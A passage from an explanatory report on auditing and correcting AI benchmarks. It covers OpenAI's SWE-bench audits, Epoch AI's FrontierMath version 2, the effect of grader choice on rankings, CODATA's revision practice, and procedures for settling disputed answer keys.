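The team used a different procedure for the other two benchmarks. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions about the physics of solids and liquids. Experts reviewed all of them, including those the model had answered correctly, and outlined their own approach before reading the reference solution. They found flaws in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

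The official answers to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges, are not public, so the experts worked out their own answers to 56 of them. Before anyone had changed a question, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on these 56 against the experts' answers, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Most of the gap must therefore come from the answers, the grading or the selection of challenges, but outsiders can't tell which because they can't compare the two sets of answers. The experts were also allowed to use AI tools, though they were responsible for checking the results, and an error they copied from a model would count in a similar model's favor.

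### OpenAI's two coding audits

OpenAI began its first coding audit after the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble solving, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team re-checked every issue they raised.

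The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, as in the Pylint example, and in 26 they were too wide, as in the SymPy example. The other 7 had assorted problems.

The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them (59.4%) flawed. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen the tasks that were most likely to have problems. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

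A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. A score of 80.9% is close to that limit, which would explain the plateau. But models sometimes pass flawed tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen the solutions in training, as OpenAI's memorization tests suggest. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

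OpenAI later audited that benchmark as well, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A filter picked out 286 suspect tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents and engineers then reviewed these tasks separately. The agents could also run the tests and study the surrounding code, which often clarifies an ambiguous instruction. OpenAI repeated the agents' investigations several times before a researcher made the final decision.

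The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. OpenAI found narrow and wide tests, tests that check too little of the requested feature, and instructions that point toward the wrong behavior. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

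This estimate is hard to square with a score of 80.3% if "broken" means "impossible". Even a model that passed every sound task would get only 70% from them. The other 10.3 points must come from the broken tasks, and 10.3 is 34% of 30. The model must therefore pass at least a third of the broken tasks. More generally, the equation for the observed score gives the pass rate on broken tasks as:

b = (observed − (1 − r)a) / r

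Here r is the share of broken tasks and a is the pass rate on sound ones. The next table gives b for an observed score of 80.3%.

| Share of tasks that are broken (r) | b if the model passes every sound task | b if it passes 90% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and researcher) | 28% | 55% |
| 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 34% | 58% |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 42% | 62% |

No model is likely to pass every sound task, so the last column is probably closer to the truth. A model could do this well on broken tasks for several reasons. One is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers saw this as the main problem in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. With 30% of tasks broken, a model that passed every sound task would also have to pass about 75 broken ones to reach 80.3%. Weak tests could account for nearly all of those 75 by the engineers' count,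 but fewer than half by the agents' count.

A model can also guess what the instructions leave out. If every similar function in a project has a name starting with "get_", a model that follows the pattern may produce the name that the tests require. Its training data may also have included the original fix, although OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of this than in SWE-bench Verified. Finally, the reviewers may have been too strict and called some tasks broken that a careful programmer could solve.

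Weak tests give credit for incomplete work, while a model that correctly infers an unstated requirement has shown some skill. OpenAI's totals don't distinguish between these two explanations, so removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score.

### Blind spots

Audits that start from failures can't find flaws that helped a model pass. OpenAI's first audit covered tasks that o3 had trouble with. In the physics study, reviewers checked only the failed questions on four of the benchmarks. This biases the corrected scores upward, because only the flawed questions that the model failed are removed.

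Ansari and colleagues started with the 202 text-only physics questions in HLE and removed 86 as flawed, all from the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But 47.3% of 202 is about 95.5 questions (the score is an average over four attempts), and 95.5 out of the remaining 116 is 82%. Removing 86 questions on which the model scored nothing would raise its score to 82% without correcting any answers. Flawed questions should be excluded, but the new score depends heavily on whether the reviewers were right about those 86. The reviewers also attributed a failure to the benchmark whenever the question or answer key was defective, even if the model's answer was wrong too.

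The remedy is to check a random sample of the items that the model passed. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this by mixing 60 questions that all twelve models had solved into their audit, without telling the auditor which they were. If OpenAI had checked a random 60 of the 362 tasks it left out and found no flaws, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of those 362 were flawed. That would add at most about 18 flawed tasks, so between 16% and 20% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

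Errors that models share with the answer key are harder to find. If a textbook mistake is in both the key and the models' training data, the models' answers will match the key and the item will look correct. A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers will also reproduce the wrong ones. Checking a random sample helps only if the checkers use evidence that the models and the key's author didn't share, such as an experiment or a fresh calculation.

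Audits can also contain bugs. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined a different kind of audit, in which researchers reword a benchmark's questions and check whether the scores change when they should. They ran one on five safety benchmarks and two small models and recorded everything that went wrong.

In one evaluation, the program changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring code never read the new labels. The models saw the original questions every time, so their scores stayed the same, which looked like evidence of robustness. In another, a program that extracted answers from the models' text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. In a test of social stereotypes, the program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99, which looked like near-perfect fairness, meant that the model almost always chose the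 stereotype.

Li and colleagues introduced another bug while fixing the first one. Their new scoring code compared how likely a model was to say each of two words, but it looked only at the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither word was among them, so the code returned a default answer. The results looked plausible, and Li and colleagues noticed the error only when they inspected the raw probabilities. They recommend that auditors publish a list of their bugs, stating how each one changed the results and whether it was introduced during a fix.

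Their evidence comes from a single case that did not involve an audit of answer keys, but similar faults can occur in such audits. In the MMStar study, one model gave unreadable answers to 154 of the 1,500 questions, and the program left those answers out of the vote. As a result, 17 of the 134 "unanimous" objections were based on the votes of only two models.

### Validation reports in the Protein Data Bank

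The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, has well over 200,000 three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Software checks every new structure, whether or not anyone suspects an error, and the archive publishes the resulting report with the entry.

A research group submits the position of each atom together with experimental data. For a structure from X-ray crystallography, the software first tests whether the arrangement is chemically plausible. It counts pairs of atoms that are impossibly close together and looks for bends in the protein chain that rarely occur in well-studied proteins. It then calculates the X-ray measurements the structure would produce and compares them with the real ones.

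Crystallographers also have a safeguard against fitting a structure too closely to its own data. They set aside a small part of the measurements, typically 5% to 10%, and don't use it when they adjust the atoms' positions. The disagreement between the structure and these held-out measurements is called R-free:

R-free = Σ |observed − calculated| / Σ observed

R-free is calculated from only the held-out measurements, and lower values are better. If it is much higher than the same figure for the rest of the data, the researchers have probably fitted their model to noise.

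The report shows how the structure ranks on each measure against the whole archive and against structures with a similar level of detail. The researchers see it before publication and can correct mistakes, and many journals ask for it when they review the paper. A poor result doesn't automatically keep a structure out of the archive, but anyone designing a drug around one part of the protein can check whether that part fits the data.

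The checks can't detect every mistake researchers made when processing the data. In 2006, Geoffrey Chang's group retracted five papers on proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes, after learning that its own software had reversed a sign in the data. The error came to light because another laboratory's structure of a related protein conflicted with the group's results.

Benchmark makers could run simple checks on every item and publish the results beside it, although they can't test a history question against the laws of chemistry. Software can confirm that the reference solution passes the item's tests and that an empty response fails them, which would have caught the grader that gave 38% to an agent that did nothing on airline tasks. It can also check whether a numerical answer is in the possible range, which would have caught the answer of −√2. At BenchGuard's prices, a review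 by five models would add about 30 cents per task. Unresolved findings could stay in the report, marked as open, so that users can decide whether to count the item.

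## Version history, correction and withdrawal

An audit identifies flawed items for a dataset's maintainers to fix. Each fix changes the test, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Users can tell from version numbers which scores they can compare, but only if a version covers everything that can affect a score.

### What a version has to fix

A benchmark's test conditions matter as well as its questions and answers. In FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, a model can run Python code while it works and submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt and the version number of each mathematical library. A model must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and its answer program can run for at most 30 seconds. A correct program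 that takes 40 seconds fails, but it could pass with a faster library.

| Part | What the version fixes | What to do with old scores if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Item text | Exact wording, images and files | Run the models on the item again |
| Reference answer | The answer and the forms that count as equal to it | Grade the saved responses again |
| Grader | The program or model, with its prompt and settings | Grade the saved responses again |
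| Software environment | Libraries, tools and time limits | Run the models again |
| Instructions | Prompt, token limits and number of attempts | Run the models again |

Regrading saved responses takes little effort and is possible even if the model is no longer available. If the question changes, however, models have to answer it again. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how Epoch had to do both in January 2026, after it found faults in two problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, had 50 problems at the time, 48 of them private.

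Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes a change log that records how Epoch handled errors in two problems. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the old solutions and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated. Epoch corrected it and ran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it. Weaker models kept their old scores, which may therefore be about two points too low.

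Other entries in the log don't involve any problem. In November 2025, Epoch multiplied the token limit by ten because models kept exceeding it. It changed the version number to 1.1.0 and reran some recent strong models. Two later version numbers mark upgrades to the evaluation software. The questions stayed the same across these versions, but a model that used to run out of tokens could score higher with the higher limit.

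### Identifiers, change logs and archives

Every item needs a permanent identifier, so that people can tell whether two results refer to the same question. Suppose the granzyme A question is item 417, and version 2 changes its wording from the "mature chain" to the chain "after removal of the signal and activation peptides". The item keeps its number because it still tests the same fact. A new question about isoform beta would need a new number. Maintainers should never reuse the number of a deleted item, because someone would eventually attach an old result to the wrong question.

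The change log for item 417 should include the date, the old and new wording, the reason for the change (a careful reader could defend 236 as the answer), the evidence, and the name of the person who approved it. It should also record whether old scores are still valid. Without the reason, a later maintainer may find the longer wording clumsy and change it back.

The log should include decisions not to change something. Epoch corrected the wording of a public FrontierMath problem and found that several models had correctly solved the problem as originally written. It left their scores unchanged because the public problems are only for illustration, and it recorded that decision.

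Old releases should stay available. Someone who finds a two-year-old score in a news article needs the old version to learn what the score measured. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) sets out 46 good practices for benchmarks and describes retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life. It recommends archiving a retired benchmark's data, code and documentation and marking the benchmark as retired. A benchmark still in use should have a named contact person and a channel for reporting problems. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether an archived file has changed since its release.

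Corrections also have to reach people who built other datasets from the old version. GSM-MC, for example, takes its answers from GSM8K, so an error corrected in GSM8K remains in GSM-MC until someone copies the correction. A notice listing the identifiers of the changed items makes this easy if the makers of the derived dataset kept those identifiers and recorded which version they used. Without such records, errors tend to stay in place, as Schnoes and colleagues found in protein databases.

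Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for publishing each model's response and score on every item. With these results, anyone can remove a faulty item and recalculate an old score, which isn't possible from a published average.

### The FrontierMath correction

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark of that name in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and other experts had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The announcement compared this rate with those of other major benchmarks and promised more expert review and bounties for reported errors.

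On May 11, 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* gave a much higher estimate, reporting that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* and its companion page for the easier tiers give the totals.

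| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch repaired nearly all the faulty problems in the easier tiers but removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4, presumably because research-level problems are harder to repair.

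If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight. The comparison is rough because the benchmark grew after the first estimate, but the gap is so large that the reviewers must have missed many errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and a small slip in a long derivation is easy to miss if the reviewer follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently.

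In 2024, no AI model solved more than 2% of the problems, so models couldn't help much in finding errors in the answer key. By 2026 they could solve many, so their answers had become useful evidence of such errors.

The change log for version 2 gives the number of corrections but not the reason for each. Epoch has to keep the problems private, but it could list their identifiers and say whether the fault was in the wording, the answer or the grader. That would show, for example, whether most of the errors were arithmetic mistakes that a second calculation would have caught.

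### How scores moved

Epoch AI found that all models' scores rose and their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if most models had been failing the faulty problems.

GPT-5 Pro's score rose modestly. It had solved 6 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the January correction added a seventh (15%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, which compares several models, gives it 20% on version 2. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies its figures from Epoch's data file, gives the more exact 19.5%, or 8 of the 41 remaining private problems. About half of the rise from 15% needed no new solution, because 7 of 41 is already 17%.

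GPT-5.5's reported score on Tier 4 rose much more, from 35% to 73%. The lower figure matches the 35.4% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, or 17 of the 48 private problems. For version 2, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* cites Epoch and gives about 75%. With 41 private problems, 73% is 30 solved and 75% is about 31, a difference of one problem.

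The corrections can't explain all of this rise. Epoch corrected at most 12 of the private Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterward, its total would have risen only from 17 to 29. To reach 30 or 31, it must also have solved at least one unchanged problem it had failed the first time. It probably solved more than one, because a model that solves three-quarters of the test is unlikely to solve every corrected problem. If it solved 9 of the 12, for example, it must have solved at least four more unchanged problems than before.

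Some of the 38-point rise could be luck, since a model's answers vary between runs. The test conditions may also have been different. The Decoder notes that Epoch used the maximum reasoning effort for the version 2 scores, and Epoch AI warns that OpenAI used a different method when it ran its own FrontierMath tests on some earlier models. The rise therefore can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

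The corrected Tier 4 didn't remain difficult for long. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. On September 12, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Astra itself scored 97.6% (40 of 41).

Version 1 would have hidden this because 17 to 19 of its 48 private problems were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and matched none of the faulty answer keys would have scored only 60% to 65%, and readers would have concluded that more than a third of the problems were still too hard for AI.

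### Comparing scores across versions

The most reliable way to compare versions of a benchmark is to run old models on the new version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch did this for a selection of notable models. The results make it possible to separate the effect of the corrections from real improvement in the models.

Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 200 items have wrong answer keys. An old model solves 96 of the 160 sound items and matches none of the wrong keys, so it scores 48%. Version 2 corrects the 40 keys. The old model had answered 24 of those items correctly, so its score rises to 60%. A new model scores 80% on version 2.

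| | Version 1 | Version 2 | The 160 unchanged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| New model | 64% | 80% | 80% |

A headline might announce a jump from 48% to 80%. It can be split like this:

total gain = (old model on version 2 − old model on version 1) + (new model on version 2 − old model on version 2)

That is 32 = 12 + 20. The corrections account for 12 points and the better model for 20.

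Version 2 gives the better estimate of the improvement because wrong answer keys shrink the new model's lead on version 1. That lead is only 16 points, and using it would attribute the other 16 points to the corrections.

If the old model is no longer available and nobody saved its responses to the corrected items, its results on the 160 unchanged items are still valid. In this example, they show the same 20-point gain. In a real benchmark, the unchanged items may differ from the rest, perhaps because errors were concentrated in one subject. There may also be too few of them, as in Tier 4, which has only about 30 unchanged private problems, each worth more than three points.

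These comparisons are harder for an index that combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026, removing three benchmarks, adding two, and upgrading three others. One upgrade revised ambiguous and erroneous questions, and another replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 of its questions. In the new version, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model (one whose developer lets others download it) widened from 3 points to 12. We can't tell from those two numbers alone how much of the change is due to the new tests. Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which places models from different periods on one continuous scale.

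### When a new grader changes the ranking

A ranking can change even if the questions, answers and responses stay the same. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from the cleaning of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems.

For the revised dataset Omni-MATH-2, a mathematician on the team read every problem twice. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), for example to restore missing information or repair mathematical notation. It also tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for a grader that only compares final answers. Most of these ask for a proof or an estimate, or rely on an image. One asks for the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the grader marked its response wrong. The revised dataset keeps all 4,428 entries, so users can filter out the tagged problems and still match the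 rest with the original.

Ballon and colleagues then gave the 4,181 untagged problems to five models and had two AI graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark the same responses. The original dataset's makers had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
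| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moves from third place to first. The choice of grader lowers its score by 6.5 points overall and by 12 points on the hardest quarter of the problems, but barely affects Kimi K2 Thinking's overall score.

To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 responses on which the graders disagreed. They set aside 14 because the problem or reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 as the height of a cone because the reference answer was written as 1/2 + √93/6.

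GPT-5 mini also made mistakes. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2 (85 divided by 17 is 5). GPT-5 described all of them correctly. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because its instructions were to trust the key. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but its explanation shows that it did not detect the missing pairs. A better grader can therefore lower a score on items with wrong keys. Ballon and colleagues did not systematically check the keys.

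A benchmark's version should specify the exact model that grades responses. "GPT-5 mini" is not enough, because a developer can update a model without changing its name. Ballon and colleagues give the dated release, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and describe the prompt. Maintainers should also save the responses so they can regrade them all if the developer withdraws that release.

### When to repair and when to withdraw

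Repair makes sense if only particular items are faulty and experts can still fix them. FrontierMath was a good candidate for repair because its problems were expensive to write, mostly private, and still difficult for many models. Withdrawal is better if the fault affects the whole benchmark. For example, if models have memorized the answers, correcting a few answer keys won't make the scores meaningful again.

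Anyone who withdraws a benchmark usually has to recommend a replacement, which may have the same faults. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes what happened with OpenAI's coding benchmarks.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Released SWE-bench Verified as a more reliable test |
| February 23, 2026 | Withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro |
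| April 2026 | Reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, with a note about evidence of memorization |
| July 2026 | Estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation |

Developers who switched in February had to look for another test five months later. OpenAI's public retraction was better than quietly dropping the benchmark, but auditing the replacement before recommending it would have been more useful.

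Old scores also remain published after a benchmark is withdrawn. Epoch's page on GPT-5.2 still lists the model's score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified. A warning beside the score would help more than an announcement on another website, because most people who see the score won't look for the announcement.

Ganhotra proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A published score should come with the results of any manual review, a list of what the reviewers removed, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should give a second score for that part. He wants the same information for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for instance, reported 73.1% on an internal coding test but did not describe what the test contained or how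 it was checked.

He also criticizes OpenAI for publishing its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could calculate a model's score on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that passed the audit. Each model would have two scores, because the AI-assisted review and the engineers disagreed about which tasks were broken. Users could ignore the disagreement if the same model ranked first on both sets of remaining tasks; otherwise, they would know that a model's lead depended on disputed verdicts.

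The main objections to an audit trail are that it takes work and can help developers tune their models to the test. The second objection is weak for benchmarks whose tasks are already public. For private ones, maintainers can publish identifiers and verdicts without the tasks. The work is a more serious problem for small academic teams, although even they could state that nobody has audited their benchmark.

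### How CODATA revises the physical constants

Physicists have a well-established system for revising numbers that thousands of people rely on. CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, has a task group that recommends values for constants such as the mass of the electron. Since 1998 it has published a new set about every four years.

The CODATA group announces a closing date, and later results wait for the next set of values. It then collects the relevant measurements and calculations and finds the values that best fit them as a whole, giving more weight to the more precise inputs. It publishes the inputs with their uncertainties and explains how it dealt with those that disagreed. The old sets remain available, and careful authors write "CODATA 2018" beside a value to show which set it came from.

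The gravitational constant, G, is the most awkward case because careful experiments disagree about its value. In 2018, a Chinese team measured it by two methods and got 6.674184 and 6.674484 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), each with an uncertainty of about 0.000078. The results differ by 0.000300, about 2.7 times the difference that their combined uncertainty (√2 × 0.000078, or about 0.00011) would typically produce. At least one of the experiments probably has an error that nobody has found.

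CODATA's group didn't choose between them. For its 2018 set, it used 16 measurements of G and multiplied all of their uncertainties by 3.9, which made them reasonably consistent with one another. It recommended 6.67430 ± 0.00015. It had gone further in its 1998 set, largely because a credible German experiment had produced a value about 0.6% higher than the others. The group made the recommended uncertainty about twelve times larger than in the previous set, so users could see that physicists had become less certain about G.

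Benchmark maintainers could copy the schedule, but models improve so quickly that four years between releases would be far too long. A release every three months would give users a stable version to work with, and maintainers could publish notices of urgent errors between releases.

A maintainer can give a range for a model's score, though not for a multiple-choice answer. Suppose experts disagree about the correct answers to 4 of the 100 questions in a test, and a model answers 80 of the other 96 correctly. Its score is between 80% and 84%, and the maintainer can show that range on the leaderboard until the experts agree.

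## Settling disputes about the correct answer

A maintainer has to find out why experts disagree about an answer before choosing a remedy, because some will agree within minutes and others never will. If one of them made an arithmetic error, a second calculation settles the matter. If they read the question differently, each may be right about their own reading, and arguing about the answer won't help.

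### Why experts disagree

| Cause | How to recognize it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | One side gives way after seeing the other's evidence or working | Correct the key |
| Ambiguous question | Each answer is right under a different reading of the words | Reword the question |
| Missing convention | Each answer follows from a different standard assumption | State the assumption, or accept every answer that a standard assumption gives |
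| Conflicting evidence | Sound sources support different answers | Narrow the question to what the evidence settles, or remove it for now |
| Professional judgment | Specialists weigh the same evidence differently | Record how many chose each answer |

A question in HLE describes a patient with a complete oculomotor palsy, the failure of a nerve that moves the eye, and asks where the damage is. The original answer was the reticular formation. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. A neurology textbook is enough to show that the original answer was wrong.

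*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an ambiguous example from a dataset of factual claims, that Lawson was first established in 1975. The Japanese company of that name dates from 1975, but the name goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. Adding "in Japan" to the claim would settle the dispute.

The HLE question about metal fatigue doesn't state how many load cycles to use as the limit, and engineers commonly use either one million or ten million. Accepting both answers is quicker than adding the number to the question, because the maintainers can regrade saved responses instead of running every model again.

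Evidence can conflict because studies measured slightly different things. One claim listed as true in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports this, but Huang and colleagues point to a 2024 study with longer follow-up that found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Both studies may be right, since the 2011 study counted acute events such as heart attacks and the 2024 study counted disease more broadly. A question limited to acute events would have a defensible answer.

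Sources can seem to conflict when one of them has been read carelessly. SciFact also lists as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind this label compared about 3,000 Swedish women and found no convincing link between common versions of the gene and the disease. But it also estimated, with wide uncertainty, that a rare version roughly doubles the odds of the disease, and geneticists regard CHEK2 as a risk gene. The label is broader than the study's findings, so the remedy is to correct the label.

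Experts can read the same evidence and still judge it differently. *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched a consensus diagnosis only 75.3% of the time. Some of the mismatches were presumably mistakes, but some biopsies are borderline.

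Plank argues in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that machine-learning researchers too often treat differences between annotators' labels as noise, when a question may have several plausible answers. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) recommends keeping annotators' differing views instead of reducing them to a majority vote.

Suppose that six of ten specialists choose B and four choose D. Under a majority key, a model that answers D gets nothing, although four specialists agree with it. The grader could instead ask the model for a probability for each option and compare these with the specialists' shares:

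penalty = Σ (specialists' share − model's probability)²

A model that gives B 60% and D 40% has a penalty of 0. A model that is certain of B has a penalty of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and one that is certain of D has 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. But ten specialists are too few to estimate the shares precisely. If six of ten choose B, the share of all specialists who would choose B could easily be anywhere from 30% to 85%.

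A cheaper option is to use one expert's answers and say so. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, suggests being explicit about whose judgment a model should reproduce. The score then measures agreement with that expert and need not be presented as accuracy.

### A dispute from start to finish

Suppose an engineer thinks the answer key for the fatigue question is wrong. Anyone should be able to file a challenge, including a developer whose model lost points on the question.

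To challenge the answer key, the engineer has to submit the item's identifier, the proposed answer, the suspected cause of the problem, and a supporting passage or calculation. A report that five AI models disagree with the key justifies reviewing the item but not changing it. Here, the engineer submits a calculation based on one million cycles and a published standard that uses that limit.

The item's author answers first, because they may know something that the record omits. The author needs a deadline, since some authors will have changed jobs or lost interest. In this case, the author cites a textbook that uses ten million cycles.

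An adjudicator who neither wrote the item nor filed the challenge then decides. The adjudicator should see both arguments without names, so that reputation doesn't influence the decision. In this case, the adjudicator finds that both limits are standard and classifies the dispute as a missing convention. The grader will accept both answers until the next release, when the question will specify ten million cycles.

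The maintainers publish the ruling with both arguments, the reason for the decision, and its effect on existing scores. Either side may appeal once, to a different adjudicator, and only with new evidence or an objection to the procedure, because the more stubborn side would usually win if appeals were unrestricted. New evidence might be, for instance, the author's finding that only one of the limits applies to the alloy in the question.

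### Making the challenger bring evidence

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a similar procedure called audit-then-score, which Huang and colleagues developed to check AI-written research reports. These reports can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult one may take hours to check against the scientific literature.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check claims in their own specialties. The students had written the research questions themselves and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. They had planted errors in 120 of these, and most of the other 23 were narrow facts with a checked citation. Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%).

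Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84% on this hidden set. The experts were therefore too trusting and must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. The hidden set is a good test of whether people notice mistakes, but a weak test of whether they wrongly reject true claims.

The experts then acted as auditors while an AI fact-checker examined the same claims. When the fact-checker disagreed with a recorded verdict, it had to submit its own verdict with evidence. The expert changed the recorded verdict only if the new argument was stronger than the existing one. Accepted changes went into a new version of the benchmark, which was used to score the fact-checker. Over three rounds with progressively stronger fact-checkers, the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%.

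The first of these rounds shows that the experts did more than copy the AI's answers. The fact-checker alone was right on 104 of the hidden claims, the experts alone on 87, and the experts after auditing on 115. The experts changed their verdict on 32 of the 40 claims that only the fact-checker had right, and kept their verdict on 19 of the 23 that only they had right.

The expert and the fact-checker were both wrong on another 16 claims, and all of those errors went undetected. The study also had no group that reviewed the claims again without the AI's arguments, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The three audit rounds took about half as much expert time as the original labeling.

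Maintainers may not need to audit every disagreement. In a simulation, auditing a random three-quarters of them gave 89.5% accuracy by the last round, and auditing half gave 85.3%. Requiring an AI auditor to agree with each human decision made little difference. It raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

Systems that can challenge the answer key can gain an unfair advantage over those that can't. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker, submitted challenges in two of the three rounds. A version of it later scored 83.4% on the resulting benchmark, against 69.1% for the best competing system, which had not submitted any. Huang and colleagues accept challenges only from a system that does better than the current benchmark on the hidden claims, which saves expert time but excludes most competitors. Letting every system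 under test challenge the key before scoring would be fairer. The hidden claims don't have this problem, because the researchers fixed those answers in advance.

Repeated updates could tune a benchmark to the challengers' style of reasoning. The maintenance rules partly address this risk by requiring experts to recheck the benchmark once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts.

### HLE-Verified

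Audit-then-score starts from individual disagreements. For HLE-Verified, released in February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, which also develops AI models, reviewed all 2,500 public HLE questions. In the first stage, outside specialists, AI models and internal experts audited each problem, answer and rationale. An item passed only if there was positive evidence that its problem and answer were sound, and 668 did.

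In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to items that looked repairable, fixing the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. They had to explain each change and reject any item they could not fix without altering what it tested. AI models sometimes suggested further repairs. An internal expert then chose one version or combined several, keeping the edits as small as possible, and the team checked the result again. This stage produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 uncertain ones.

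The "revised" items include some where the team corrected only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. Between 71% and 97% of the answer defects, depending on the subject, were plain errors rather than incomplete or badly formatted answers.

Zhai and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty problem or answer. The next table gives their results for text-only questions.

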